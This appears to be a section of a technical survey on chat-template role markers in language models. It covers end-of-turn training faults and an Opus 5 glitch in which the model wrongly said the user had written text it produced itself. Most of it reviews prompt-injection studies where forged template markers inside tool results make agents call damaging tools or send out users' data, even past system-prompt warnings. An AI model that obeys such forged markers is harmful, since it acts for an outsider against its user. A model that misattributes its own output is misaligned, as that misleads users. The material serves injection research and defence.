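The end of a turn is more fragile because the model has to produce the closing marker itself, and it learns to do so only if the loss includes that marker. Training software processes several conversations at once and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, which it excludes from the loss. A common shortcut is to use the closing marker as padding instead of adding a new token. If the software identifies padding by token ID, it then excludes the real closing markers too.

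Here is the reply "Hello user" from the fourteen-token example, with two padding tokens after it and the final line break left out:

| Token | $m_t$ with separate padding | $m_t$ with the closing marker as padding |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 1 | 1 |
| " user" | 1 | 1 |
| closes the turn | 1 | 0 |
| padding | 0 | 0 |
| padding | 0 | 0 |

With the mask on the right, the closing marker is never the target of a prediction that counts toward the loss. Each training step only lowers the marker's probability, as it does for a token that never occurs in the training text, so training makes the model less likely to stop.

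Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, warn against reusing the end-of-sequence token as padding. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and write that a model trained with this shortcut often keeps producing summary text without stopping. With a separate padding token, their final models always learned to end their summaries. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) gives the same warning and uses a spare reserved token for padding.

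The same fault can arise without padding. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a guide to a widely used training program, says that computing the loss on only the assistant's tokens requires a chat template with special keywords around the assistant's text. If a developer puts the second keyword just before the closing marker instead of after it, the mask again excludes the marker.

If a model fails to stop at the end of its reply, what it writes next depends on the rest of its training. If the loss also covered the user's messages, the model has been trained to write them, so the user's next turn is a natural continuation. If the loss covered only the words of the replies, the model may keep answering, as Huang and colleagues' summarisers did. Some of this behaviour is left over from pretraining. Lambert describes a small exercise with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, which at first rambles,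 repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on conversations, it answers concisely and stops.

A correctly trained model can also continue past the end of its turn if the serving software stops only at a different token. In its guide, Hugging Face tells developers who fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B to set the end token to the one that closes a turn in the model's chat template. Otherwise, the model may close its turn correctly while the software continues generation. The user normally speaks next, so the model would probably write a user turn.

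Diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right, can end their answers too early. Some developers pad the training examples with end tokens and count all of them in the loss, so the models learn to give end tokens a high probability at nearly every position. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) keeps one end token for the real end and fills the remaining space with a repeating cycle of different padding tokens. If it used only one padding token, the model would become overconfident about that token instead.

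### Asking a chat model to write the user's turn

Researchers sometimes put markers in unusual places on purpose. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the markers that open a user turn, with no message after them, and the model wrote a plausible user request. The researchers then had the model answer its own request in the normal way, and collected 4 million request-and-answer pairs like this. On some tasks, a Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on the pairs did about as well as Meta's own chat version.

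According to Xu and colleagues, this works even for models whose developers left the user's messages out of the loss. These models have learned to read the opening of a user turn but have had no direct practice at continuing it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models retain some implicit memory of the requests they read, but did not test this. Pretraining could also contribute, since the web contains many questions and the word "user" is an ordinary token.

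The model's ability to write as the user is much weaker later in a conversation. When Xu and colleagues opened a second user turn after the model's answer, the model, especially the 8-billion-parameter version, sometimes stopped writing as the user, so they added a system prompt to keep it in the role.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) studied this second turn in eleven newer open models. Each model answered a test question, then wrote the next user message. Another language model judged whether that message reacted to the answer, as a real user's might. When the models always chose the most likely token, few messages did, and the failures differed by model family. Qwen3.5 models repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer (70.2%). GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, most often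 wrote planning text in the assistant's voice (43.0%).

These failures suggest that the models learned different things about the same kind of marker. In Qwen3.5, the marker prompts the model to write user text, but the text is the kind that opens a conversation, much as in Magpie. In gpt-oss, the preceding answer seems to influence the output more than the marker does. Model size made little difference. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems but wrote a fitting follow-up to only 0.8% of them.

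The ability is sometimes present, however. When Shekkizhar and colleagues let the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 produce less likely tokens, its rate on those problems rose from 0% to 22%. When they cut off the end of GLM-4.7's answers to give a user an obvious reason to complain, its rate rose from 1% to 55%.

Training a model only on the assistant's side of a conversation also changes what it writes on the user's side. Shekkizhar and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3.5 model on multi-turn conversations, using a loss mask so that only the assistant's tokens counted. On an instruction-following test, the share of fitting user messages it wrote rose from 1% to 48%, but its mathematics score fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept its mathematics score, but its share of fitting user messages rose only to 10%.

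### Empty reasoning blocks

Some chat templates write an empty reasoning block, with opening and closing markers but nothing between them. In an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a user asks for 2 times 3 and the assistant calls a multiplication tool. The template puts an empty reasoning block before the call. When the tool's result arrives, the software runs the template again on the longer conversation, and the block is now missing from the earlier turn.

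The model then continues from a history that differs from the one in which it made the call. A model from such a family has probably seen both versions in training, so a sensible answer after an empty block is little evidence of how far its behaviour generalises. The mismatch is more serious for developers who train on the model's own conversations, because they may train on a sequence the model never produced. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes a related problem. If the software tokenizes the whole conversation only at the end, it loses track of which tokens came from the assistant and which from a tool. It then has to work this out from the role markers, and any error carries over into the loss mask.

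### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found that a short message that looks like the start of a longer text could make the model continue the message instead of answering it. The forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* collects their reports. In some cases the model wrote a long exchange with both speakers labelled in plain text. When the person who started the thread asked the model why it had written the text, it consistently said the user had written it.

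Attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. One user got it about 70% of the time with reasoning set to low or medium. Another failed in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. A third got it almost every time through an outside service with reasoning turned off. Someone else compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that the effect was impossible to produce on some. At least one user later found that it had stopped working on the website.

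The thread's main explanation is that the model behaves like a base model and completes what looks like an unfinished prompt. That fits the symptom, but the supposed user messages also contained many of Claude's stylistic habits, such as using the word "genuinely". Many outputs resembled conversations about mental health or AI safety. Some users attributed this to safety training, while others thought people were more likely to post striking examples.

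None of these users could see the token ids that reached the model. A template fault that dropped the opening of the assistant's turn could look much the same to them, and it would also fit the differences between accounts and services. The template may also have been intact, in which case the unfinished wording affected the model more than a marker it had processed correctly many times.

### Gradual and sudden failures

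Each extra start token raises the loss a little. Removing the start token can be just as mild or can ruin the model's output, and a developer can't predict which from the token itself. Stopping is all-or-nothing, so a reply with no stop token runs on.

Average loss is a poor guide to this last fault. Take a reply of 200 tokens, and suppose that the probability of the closing marker at the end falls from 0.9 to 0.001. The average loss per token rises by only

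$$\frac{\ln(0.9/0.001)}{200} \approx 0.034$$

That is about as much harm as a doubled start token does to a Llama model, but this model would now keep generating past the end of its reply 999 times in 1,000.

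## The case that a marker carries its authority wherever it appears

A role marker in its proper place changes how a model treats the text that follows. *The Self-Correction Illusion* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B had to check its reasoning on 30 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong intermediate result. The model explicitly rejected the wrong result in 40% of cases when the researchers repeated it in a neutral wrapper with no role, and in 70% when they put the same text in a system message, labelled as a memory. A nonsense label produced a lower rate, so part of the increase came from the word "memory".

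Developers want markers to have this kind of effect at genuine boundaries. According to the second explanation, markers have it anywhere, even in the middle of a web page, because the model has learned to treat the marker's input vector as meaning roughly "a new turn with instructions begins here". If so, a forged marker should have a much stronger effect when it is encoded as a reserved id than when the same characters are split into subword tokens.

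### The same characters with different ids

Zhan and colleagues built their study around this prediction. Chang and colleagues had earlier shown that wrapping an injected instruction in a model's own chat template raised the injection's success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools. But a template supplies both recognisable text and reserved ids, so it was unclear which of them caused the increase.

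For their main experiments, Zhan and colleagues used another test, InjecAgent. The model works on a user's request and reads a tool result that contains an outsider's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool the outsider wanted. In "direct harm" cases that tool does damage, and in "data stealing" cases it sends out the user's data. The researchers drew 400 cases of each kind and prepared four versions of every prompt:

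| Version | How the forged markers reach the model | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | as reserved ids | none |
| Split | as ordinary subwords | 7 to 33 |
| Matched | as reserved ids | as many as Split, added elsewhere |
| Plaintext | no markers, only role labels in plain words | not matched |

The first three versions decode to exactly the same characters. Matched is there because splitting a marker has two effects: it removes the reserved id and makes the sequence longer. To get the same length with the ids intact, the researchers split ordinary words at the start of the tool result into smaller pieces. They then defined the identity gap as the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between the two versions of equal length:

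$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

In direct-harm cases on Llama-3.1-8B, Matched succeeded 97.8% of the time and Split 39.7%, a gap of about 58 percentage points, or roughly 230 of the 400 cases. Reserved succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the extra tokens alone barely reduced the attack's success. The comparison, if anything, understates the gap, because Matched divides words in ways the tokenizer never would, while the markers in Split get the tokenizer's standard encoding. If the unusual divisions make the attack less effective, they lower only the Matched rate.

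Small gaps need some care because up to 23.7% of individual cases changed outcome between identical runs. The models always chose the most likely token, but the serving software's batching changes the order of its arithmetic, which can change the result. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

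### Results in four model families

| Model | Attack | Matched (%) | Split (%) | Plaintext (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
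| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

In three of the four families, the gap is between 39 and 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, a forged template's text, without its reserved ids, did worse than plain words. In the fourth family, Qwen3-8B, the gap is small for direct harm and not significant for data stealing, and most of the template's effect comes from its text.

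The large gaps persisted in several checks. When the researchers put the extra tokens next to the marker instead of at the start of the tool result, the gap fell substantially only on Llama-3.1, where it stayed above 40 points. A second inference program gave nearly the same result for Llama-3.1, 55.0 points against 55.2 on the same cases. The gap also does not depend on a token being labelled "special" in the tokenizer's settings. Many configurations leave that label off the tokens that mark tool calls and results, and a forged block made only of unlabelled tokens still produced gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points.

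A more serious limitation is that the main runs used only one fixed forged block per family. With two other blocks, Llama-3.1's gap stayed between 54 and 62 points. Qwen3-8B's gap was 18.8 points with one block and about zero with the other, which succeeded roughly 94% of the time in every version. Qwen3-8B's gap therefore depends heavily on the forged block used.

Zhan and colleagues also tested changing only the role name inside the block, from "system" to "user". In Qwen's format, the role name is an ordinary word that follows the reserved id. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, the gap changed by less than three points, so the effect there depended on the reserved boundary, not the rank of the role it introduced. On GLM-4.5, where the role is part of the reserved token itself, the gap fell from 59 to 34 points. The user marker was a much stronger attack than the system marker when both were split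 into subwords.

### How Qwen3-8B manages without the reserved id

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the gap in success rate between the versions with reserved ids and Split grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points for direct harm. The versions with reserved ids became slightly more successful, while Split's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. In a repeat with both settings run together, the share of Split replies with no tool call rose from 25% with reasoning on to 64% with it off.

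With reasoning on, the identity gap is small even though Qwen3-8B is sensitive to the reserved id. This is likely because the model can identify a forged turn in two ways. It responds directly to the id or, if there is none, infers from the text that a new turn has begun. The second way usually takes some reasoning, and with reasoning on, both lead to the same tool call.

The larger Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern less strongly. Its gap rose from 17.6 to 34.7 points when reasoning was turned off. GLM-4.5's gap barely changed, but its Split rate was already about 12% and could not fall much further. On GLM-4.5, the versions without reserved ids lost 60% to 99% of their success when reasoning was turned off, while those with reserved ids lost 5% to 16%.

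Qwen3-8B's behaviour with reasoning on better fits a rival view, that style outweighs tags when the two conflict. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) reach this conclusion in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, using classifiers applied to a model's internal activations.

### Gaps on longer tasks

InjecAgent scores only the next tool call, which may not lead to any harm. AgentDojo runs a whole task over many turns, executes the tools and checks whether the outsider's goal was reached. On 409 combinations of a user's task and an injected one, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The gap varied widely by setting, and for Qwen3-8B it was 27.4 points on travel tasks but 2.2 on banking tasks.

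Qwen3-8B's overall gap on AgentDojo is slightly larger than its 8.1-point gap on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, but the other models' gaps are smaller. Llama-3.1's gap is 12.4 points on AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 58.2 on InjecAgent, and Seed-OSS-36B's is at most 15.3, compared with 58.6. One reason is that every version of the attack succeeds much less often on long tasks. In relative terms, splitting the markers reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 by about 65% on the banking tasks, from 19.1% to 6.7%, and by 59% on the direct-harm cases. For Seed-OSS-36B, the reductions were 66% and 69%. In these two models, the reserved ids therefore account for about the same share of the attack's success on both tests.

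Worse task performance also doesn't explain this result. On the same banking tasks, Llama-3.1 completed the user's own task in 26.6% of runs with reserved ids and 24.0% with split markers.

### Replacing only the vector at the marker

A reserved id and its subword spelling differ in length as well as in their vectors. To study the vector alone, Zhan and colleagues left the whole sequence of ids in place and replaced only the input vectors at the positions of the forged markers. Nothing else in the prompt changed. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases on two models:

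| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| another reserved token's | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| average of the marker's subwords | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| for comparison: markers split into subwords | 39.8 | 78.2 |

On Llama-3.1, the average of the subword vectors has much less effect than the marker's own trained vector, although both represent the same characters. The Laguna developers initialized their new role markers with this kind of average. If Llama-3.1 is typical, such a marker starts with only part of its eventual power and gains the rest in training.

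Another reserved token's vector works nearly as well as the original. The substitute on Llama-3.1 was a token that marks calls to built-in tools, and on Qwen3-8B it was the end-of-document marker, which also serves as padding. The models had learned to use these tokens for other purposes, and neither token normally opens a turn. The result supports the claim that the authority lies in the vector and not in the particular id, but it fits less well with the idea that the vector means "a new turn begins here". The learned signal may be broader, something like "this token is structure, not content", with the role name and layout supplying the rest.

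The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker, because the results for the marker's own vector and the split version differed by only about six points. The experiment also changes the model's input directly, which someone who can only write text cannot do. Still, Zhan and colleagues found that a determined adversary can invoke the marker's authority even after the reserved ids are removed.

### Before and after instruction tuning

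If the authority is learned, it should be weaker in a model that has not yet had its training on conversations. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models do not reliably end their turns, so counting tool calls would not have been a fair test. Instead, the researchers added the beginning of a tool call to each prompt and read the model's scores, called logits, for the first token of the tool name. With $\ell_a$ as the score for the outsider's tool and $\ell_u$ as the score for the user's, the gap becomes

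$$\Delta_{\text{logit}} = (\ell_a - \ell_u)_{\text{Matched}} - (\ell_a - \ell_u)_{\text{Split}}$$

A gap of $d$ means that the reserved ids multiply the odds of the outsider's tool over the user's by $e^d$.

| Model | Gap in base model | Gap after instruction tuning | Effect on the odds after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 | × 2,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 | × 2.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 | × 1.4 |

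Reserved markers increased the preference for the outsider's tool in all three instruction-tuned models. They did not meaningfully increase it in any of the base models, and they reduced it in two. The negative effect of the extra tokens did not differ significantly between the base and tuned versions of any model, so tuning had not simply made the models more sensitive to unusual tokenization.

The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, which is hard to compare across models. Seed-OSS-36B has one of the largest gaps in attack success but the smallest one here after tuning. The researchers used the opening of a Qwen3 tool call for every model, and Seed-OSS-36B uses a different format, so its scores may come from a prompt it handles poorly.

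Zhan and colleagues attribute the change to where markers appear in later training. Reserved markers appear only at genuine boundaries, after which the model has to respond to a new speaker. The marker's vector therefore reliably signals that a turn with instructions may have begun. A forged marker that reaches the model as the same token ID has the same vector.

The way models are trained makes it plausible that a marker carries its authority wherever it appears. Suppose one model responds to the marker only at real boundaries and another responds to it anywhere. If the training data never contain a marker inside content, both models make the same predictions on that data and have the same loss, so the data don't favour the first model. The first model would also have to learn to check the marker's position in addition to its vector.

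The two explanations also differ on what instruction tuning should do. If misplaced markers caused trouble because of too little training, instruction tuning should reduce the trouble, but in these three pairs it made the misplaced marker more powerful.

### An assistant marker in the middle of a reply

Markers that nobody has forged can also have their trained effect outside their usual place. Chat models often learn to refuse a harmful request in the first few words of a reply, but they tend to continue a harmful reply once it is under way. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted such replies and inserted the assistant header, the sequence of tokens that normally comes between the user's message and the answer. They then let the model write up to 20 more tokens and checked for a refusal.

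On four sets of harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful reply. Inserting the header raised the refusal rate to between 79.2% and 93.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training in which refusals repeatedly followed the header, so that its tokens came to trigger the model's judgement of whether to refuse. A simple classifier using the model's activations at the inserted header distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. It was considerably less accurate when it used the activations at the last token the model had written.

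The result supports the claim that a marker works away from its trained position, but it does not isolate the effect of the reserved id. The header also includes the ordinary word "assistant", which often gave the classifier a clearer signal than any other token in the header. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same header encoded as subwords. A marker was also not necessary, since Gemma-2-9B flagged 95.0% to 99.2% of the same cases when asked in plain words whether its reply was harmful.

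### A null result on Qwen3-8B

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already compared reserved and split markers and found practically no difference. In cases where their forged template succeeded on Qwen3-8B and an ordinary injected instruction failed, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the target tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets that make a marker look like a tag lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than on special tokens.

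Zhan and colleagues repeated the single-character split in their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points, far more than the usual subword split did. They then selected cases as Deng and colleagues had and measured the probability of the outsider's tool. That probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, but it fell from 95.52% to 55.72% on Llama-3.1.

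Their explanation is a ceiling effect. When a probability is this close to 100%, the model's preferences can change a lot without visibly moving it. Qwen3-8B's odds fell from about 50,000:1 to about 700:1, a factor of 70, while Llama-3.1's fell from about 21:1 to 1.3:1, a factor of 17. These figures are rough because they start from averages over many cases, but by this measure Qwen3-8B was affected more, even though its probability did not visibly change.

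Differences between the two studies weaken this reconciliation. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call. Zhan and colleagues supplied that opening and measured which tool the model would name next. Their measure therefore excludes cases where the model makes no call, which is how many of the split attacks failed when reasoning was off. The forged templates also differed, and Deng and colleagues had optimised theirs. One of Zhan and colleagues' alternative blocks produced no identity gap on Qwen3-8B, so a strong enough template may have little need for reserved ids on that model. Because of the ceiling effect, the null result can't rule out a role for the ids, but that doesn't prove they mattered in Deng and colleagues' cases.

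### When the system message warns against injected instructions

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) reports an independent test that does not rely on tool calls. Five open-weight models classified a text or answered questions about it, and the text contained an injected instruction to output a certain string. With a system message that only stated the task, the models followed the instruction 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with a forged user turn whose markers were encoded as ordinary text, and 99.9% with the same turn when its markers were encoded as reserved ids. The reserved ids added only 7.1 points, nearly all from one model, Ministral-3-8B. With a differently worded instruction, they added nothing on average.

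This looks like evidence against Zhan and colleagues, but here too the attack was already so successful that the ids could add little. Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message that the user's text was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it:

| Model | No markers (%) | Forged turn as text (%) | Forged turn as reserved ids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
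| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the warning almost completely stopped the plain instruction but had hardly any effect on the forged turn with reserved ids. This is consistent with the marker ending the text that the warning covers. Yang and colleagues did not control for the extra tokens, but those made little difference in Zhan and colleagues' tests. On gpt-oss-20b the warning did nothing, so the comparison is little evidence of how that model treats markers. On Qwen3.8-27B, the ids mattered in a forged tool result instead. With the warning, it succeeded 53.4% of the time with reserved ids and 0.7% without them.

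But Yang and colleagues also found that, with the plain task message, a forged system turn succeeded less often with reserved ids than as ordinary text, 46.9% against 68.0% on average. On Llama-3.1 the rates were 25.7% and 90.9%. If a reserved marker gave authority to whatever followed it, the ids should have helped. They point out that without the reserved ids, the marker's text and the injected instruction stay inside the turn the model is answering. With them, the instruction may end up in a separate turn that the model does not answer. If so, the models were treating the marker as a real boundary in both experiments, and in this one the boundary made the attack less effective.

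## The case that models infer roles from style and place

In most conversations, a model could work out who is speaking without any markers. Short requests usually come from the user, JSON usually comes from a tool, and the text at the beginning is usually the system message. According to the third explanation, models rely on such cues so heavily that a marker has little effect when the style or position of the text points to another role. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and speech instead of checking an ID card. The guess is usually right, but a stranger can cause a wrong guess by dressing differently.

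### Why training may favour style

If style and markers always agree in training, a model can learn to infer roles from either. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations in which users, tools and the assistant each favoured different tokens. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had nothing to separate the speakers, as in much of the text on the web. The model was then trained on conversations with proper markers. It tracked roles almost perfectly in ordinary conversations, but when a tool message contained tokens typical of users, it responded as if the user had spoken. It attended almost entirely to nearby content rather than to the markers.

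A simple rule would produce this behaviour. Let $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ be the frequencies of token $x$ in user and tool messages. The score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

is positive for tokens more typical of users and negative for tokens more typical of tools, so its average over a message usually has the right sign. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer model can identify roles from such an average, and that the same design with other weights can follow only the genuine markers. The proof doesn't settle which rule a large model learns.

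### How role probes work

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* investigates this in full-size models using role probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a token's role from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes at each position). Real conversations are poor training data for these probes because user messages have user markers and are also written in a user's style, so a probe could learn to detect either one.

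The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model, up to 1,024 tokens long, and put each passage inside the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They defined a marker as everything the template needs to open or close a role, including the role's name and any line breaks, so their results apply to whole markers, not reserved ids alone.

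The researchers also had to control for position, because in many templates the assistant's answer follows a reasoning block and so starts later than text in other roles. They filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the other sequences.

They then trained the probe on the activations $h_t$ of the content tokens, usually from a middle layer:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

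Here $r$ is a role, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the probe's learned weights. The probe outputs a probability for each role. A token's "reasoning score", for example, is its probability of the reasoning role. The researchers left out the marker tokens themselves, since a probe could recognise those without learning anything about the text they enclose.

Every passage appears in all five roles, so neither its words nor its position helps the probe identify the role. The probe can beat chance only by using the traces that markers leave in the activations of the text they surround. Each probe also had to work on real conversations, which its training data did not include.

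### One conversation with three sets of markers

The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The user asks two questions, and the model reasons in writing before each answer. The researchers ran the conversation through the model with its correct markers, then with no markers, and finally with a single pair of user markers around everything. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role:

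| Markers | Reasoning text (%) | User text (%) | Answer text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| none | 83 | 75 | 92 |
| user markers around everything | 85 | 82 | 92 |

With the correct markers, user and answer tokens had reasoning scores of only 3% and 5%, so the probe does separate the roles. Removing the markers barely changed the scores, which suggests that the probe wasn't relying on them. In the last version, every token was labeled as user text, but the reasoning text had a user score of only 2% and the answer text only 1%.

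The researchers conclude that sounding like reasoning and having reasoning markers produce the same internal signal, and that style wins when the two conflict.

The cue can be as small as a space. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so "The" as the first word has no space before it and gets a different token id from "The" in mid-sentence. The version without the space strongly raises the reasoning score, while the version with the space does not. Part of the apparent effect of style therefore comes from an ordinary token that the model has learned to associate with the position right after a marker.

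### User messages inside tool markers

The researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations on four models. People had written the user messages, and each model wrote its own replies, so that the assistant's text would have that model's usual style. This time the false markers were tool markers, around the whole conversation. The scores here are for the user's text:

| Model | User score, correct markers (%) | User score, tool markers (%) | Tool score, correct markers (%) | Tool score, tool markers (%) |
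|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 4.1 | 19.5 |

User text inside tool markers still scored 76% to 88% as user text. The assistant's text was less affected, scoring 85% to 98% as assistant text. The pattern held from the early layers onwards.

The tool markers did raise the tool score in all four models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio of user score to tool score fell from about 20 to about 4, but the style of the text had made the ratio so high that the user score was still well ahead.

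Edelman and colleagues found something similar without probes. They put the contents of several real messages into one message and asked the model whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on closed models. Qwen3.5-27B answered wrongly every time, and the misleading content often fooled GPT-5.4 too. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made the mistake, so not every model relies on content.

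### A system prompt at token 100

The experiments so far put text inside the wrong markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* also reports an experiment that puts a correct marker in the wrong place. That experiment is the most direct evidence on how models treat a role marker outside its trained position.

The researchers took 200 conversations, removed all the markers and shuffled the turns. At token 100 they inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt with its proper markers. They used the same probes as before, which had learned the roles from sequences with matching positions. If the markers determined the role, the system score should have jumped at token 100.

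Unmarked text at the very start had a system score close to 100%, although it was only part of a conversation. The score then fell almost steadily with position. The genuine system prompt scored about 5%, much the same as the unmarked text before it. In a second version, the system prompt came first, and the score also fell quickly as the text went on.

A likely reason is that the system message nearly always comes first in training, so a model can recognise it by position as reliably as by its markers. Some templates require this order. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) notes that Qwen3.5's template rejects a system message anywhere else. The result also fits earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned to separate roles can learn to rely on how close a passage is to the beginning of the text.

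A low system score means only that the text did not register as system text. The misplaced marker may still have opened a new turn without giving it the system's authority. That could explain the apparent conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that a forged marker has a strong effect in the middle of a tool result. In two of the models they tested, the turn boundary mattered but the role's rank hardly did. Nobody has tested both findings on the same prompts.

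The experiment covers one model, one system prompt and one position, with other models left to future work. Each of the probe's training sequences contained only one role, so the probe was never trained to recognise a marker in the middle of a conversation. This could partly explain its low score at token 100.

### Whether early text is obeyed like system text

If early text takes on the system's authority, models should tend to obey whichever instruction comes first. Laddha and colleagues tested this by giving 14 open models conflicting instructions. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how the instructions were delivered. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When each line had its own message, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Position therefore affects which instruction models follow,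 but coming first does not guarantee authority, and the effect depends on where the message boundaries are.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy in the opening system message took precedence less often than the same labelled text in an opening user message, even though system messages rank higher. (For gpt-oss, the policy was in the developer message, which ranks just below the system message.) The gap appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

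gpt-oss-20b behaved differently in a test by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They compared two conflicting instructions inside one user message with the same pair split between the system and the user. The split raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with the first instruction by 20 points. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 29. So in the very model that gave a misplaced system prompt a score of 5%, a system message in its usual place does carry authority, and more than its early position alone can explain.

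### Scores and obedience

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tests whether probe scores are related to what the model does. In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b acts as an agent that has to summarise a web page containing an injected instruction. The instruction was the same in all 1,000 attempts, and only the text around it varied. The researchers computed the user score from the instruction's tokens alone, before the model replied. The model obeyed the instruction in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

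The user score still predicted obedience in a logistic regression that controlled for the kind of surrounding text, since some kinds might work better for other reasons. The score's coefficient was 6.01, so a score 10 points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of obedience.

They also added text to harmful requests, either in the style of the model's own reasoning or making the same argument in ordinary prose. With ordinary prose, the average reasoning score of the added text fell from 79% to 29% for gpt-oss-20b, and the average compliance rate across six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%. This is the best evidence that style affects behaviour, because the argument stayed the same. However, another language model wrote the plain versions and may have changed more than the style.

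On 160 prompts with ordinary conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of the system score to the user score also helped predict which instruction the model would follow, with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The number of tokens alone gave 0.59.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, fitted new role probes to two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They tested how well the system score separated injected text from harmless text, once for injections the model obeyed and once for those it ignored. The AUC was 0.82 for obeyed injections and 0.63 for ignored ones on Qwen, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma. Both differences are in the same direction as the earlier result, but the gap on Gemma is small, and the obeyed and ignored injections may also have differed in wording, length or type of request. In both models, a measure of attention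 to the injected text identified the obeyed injections better than the system score did.

### Limits of the probe evidence

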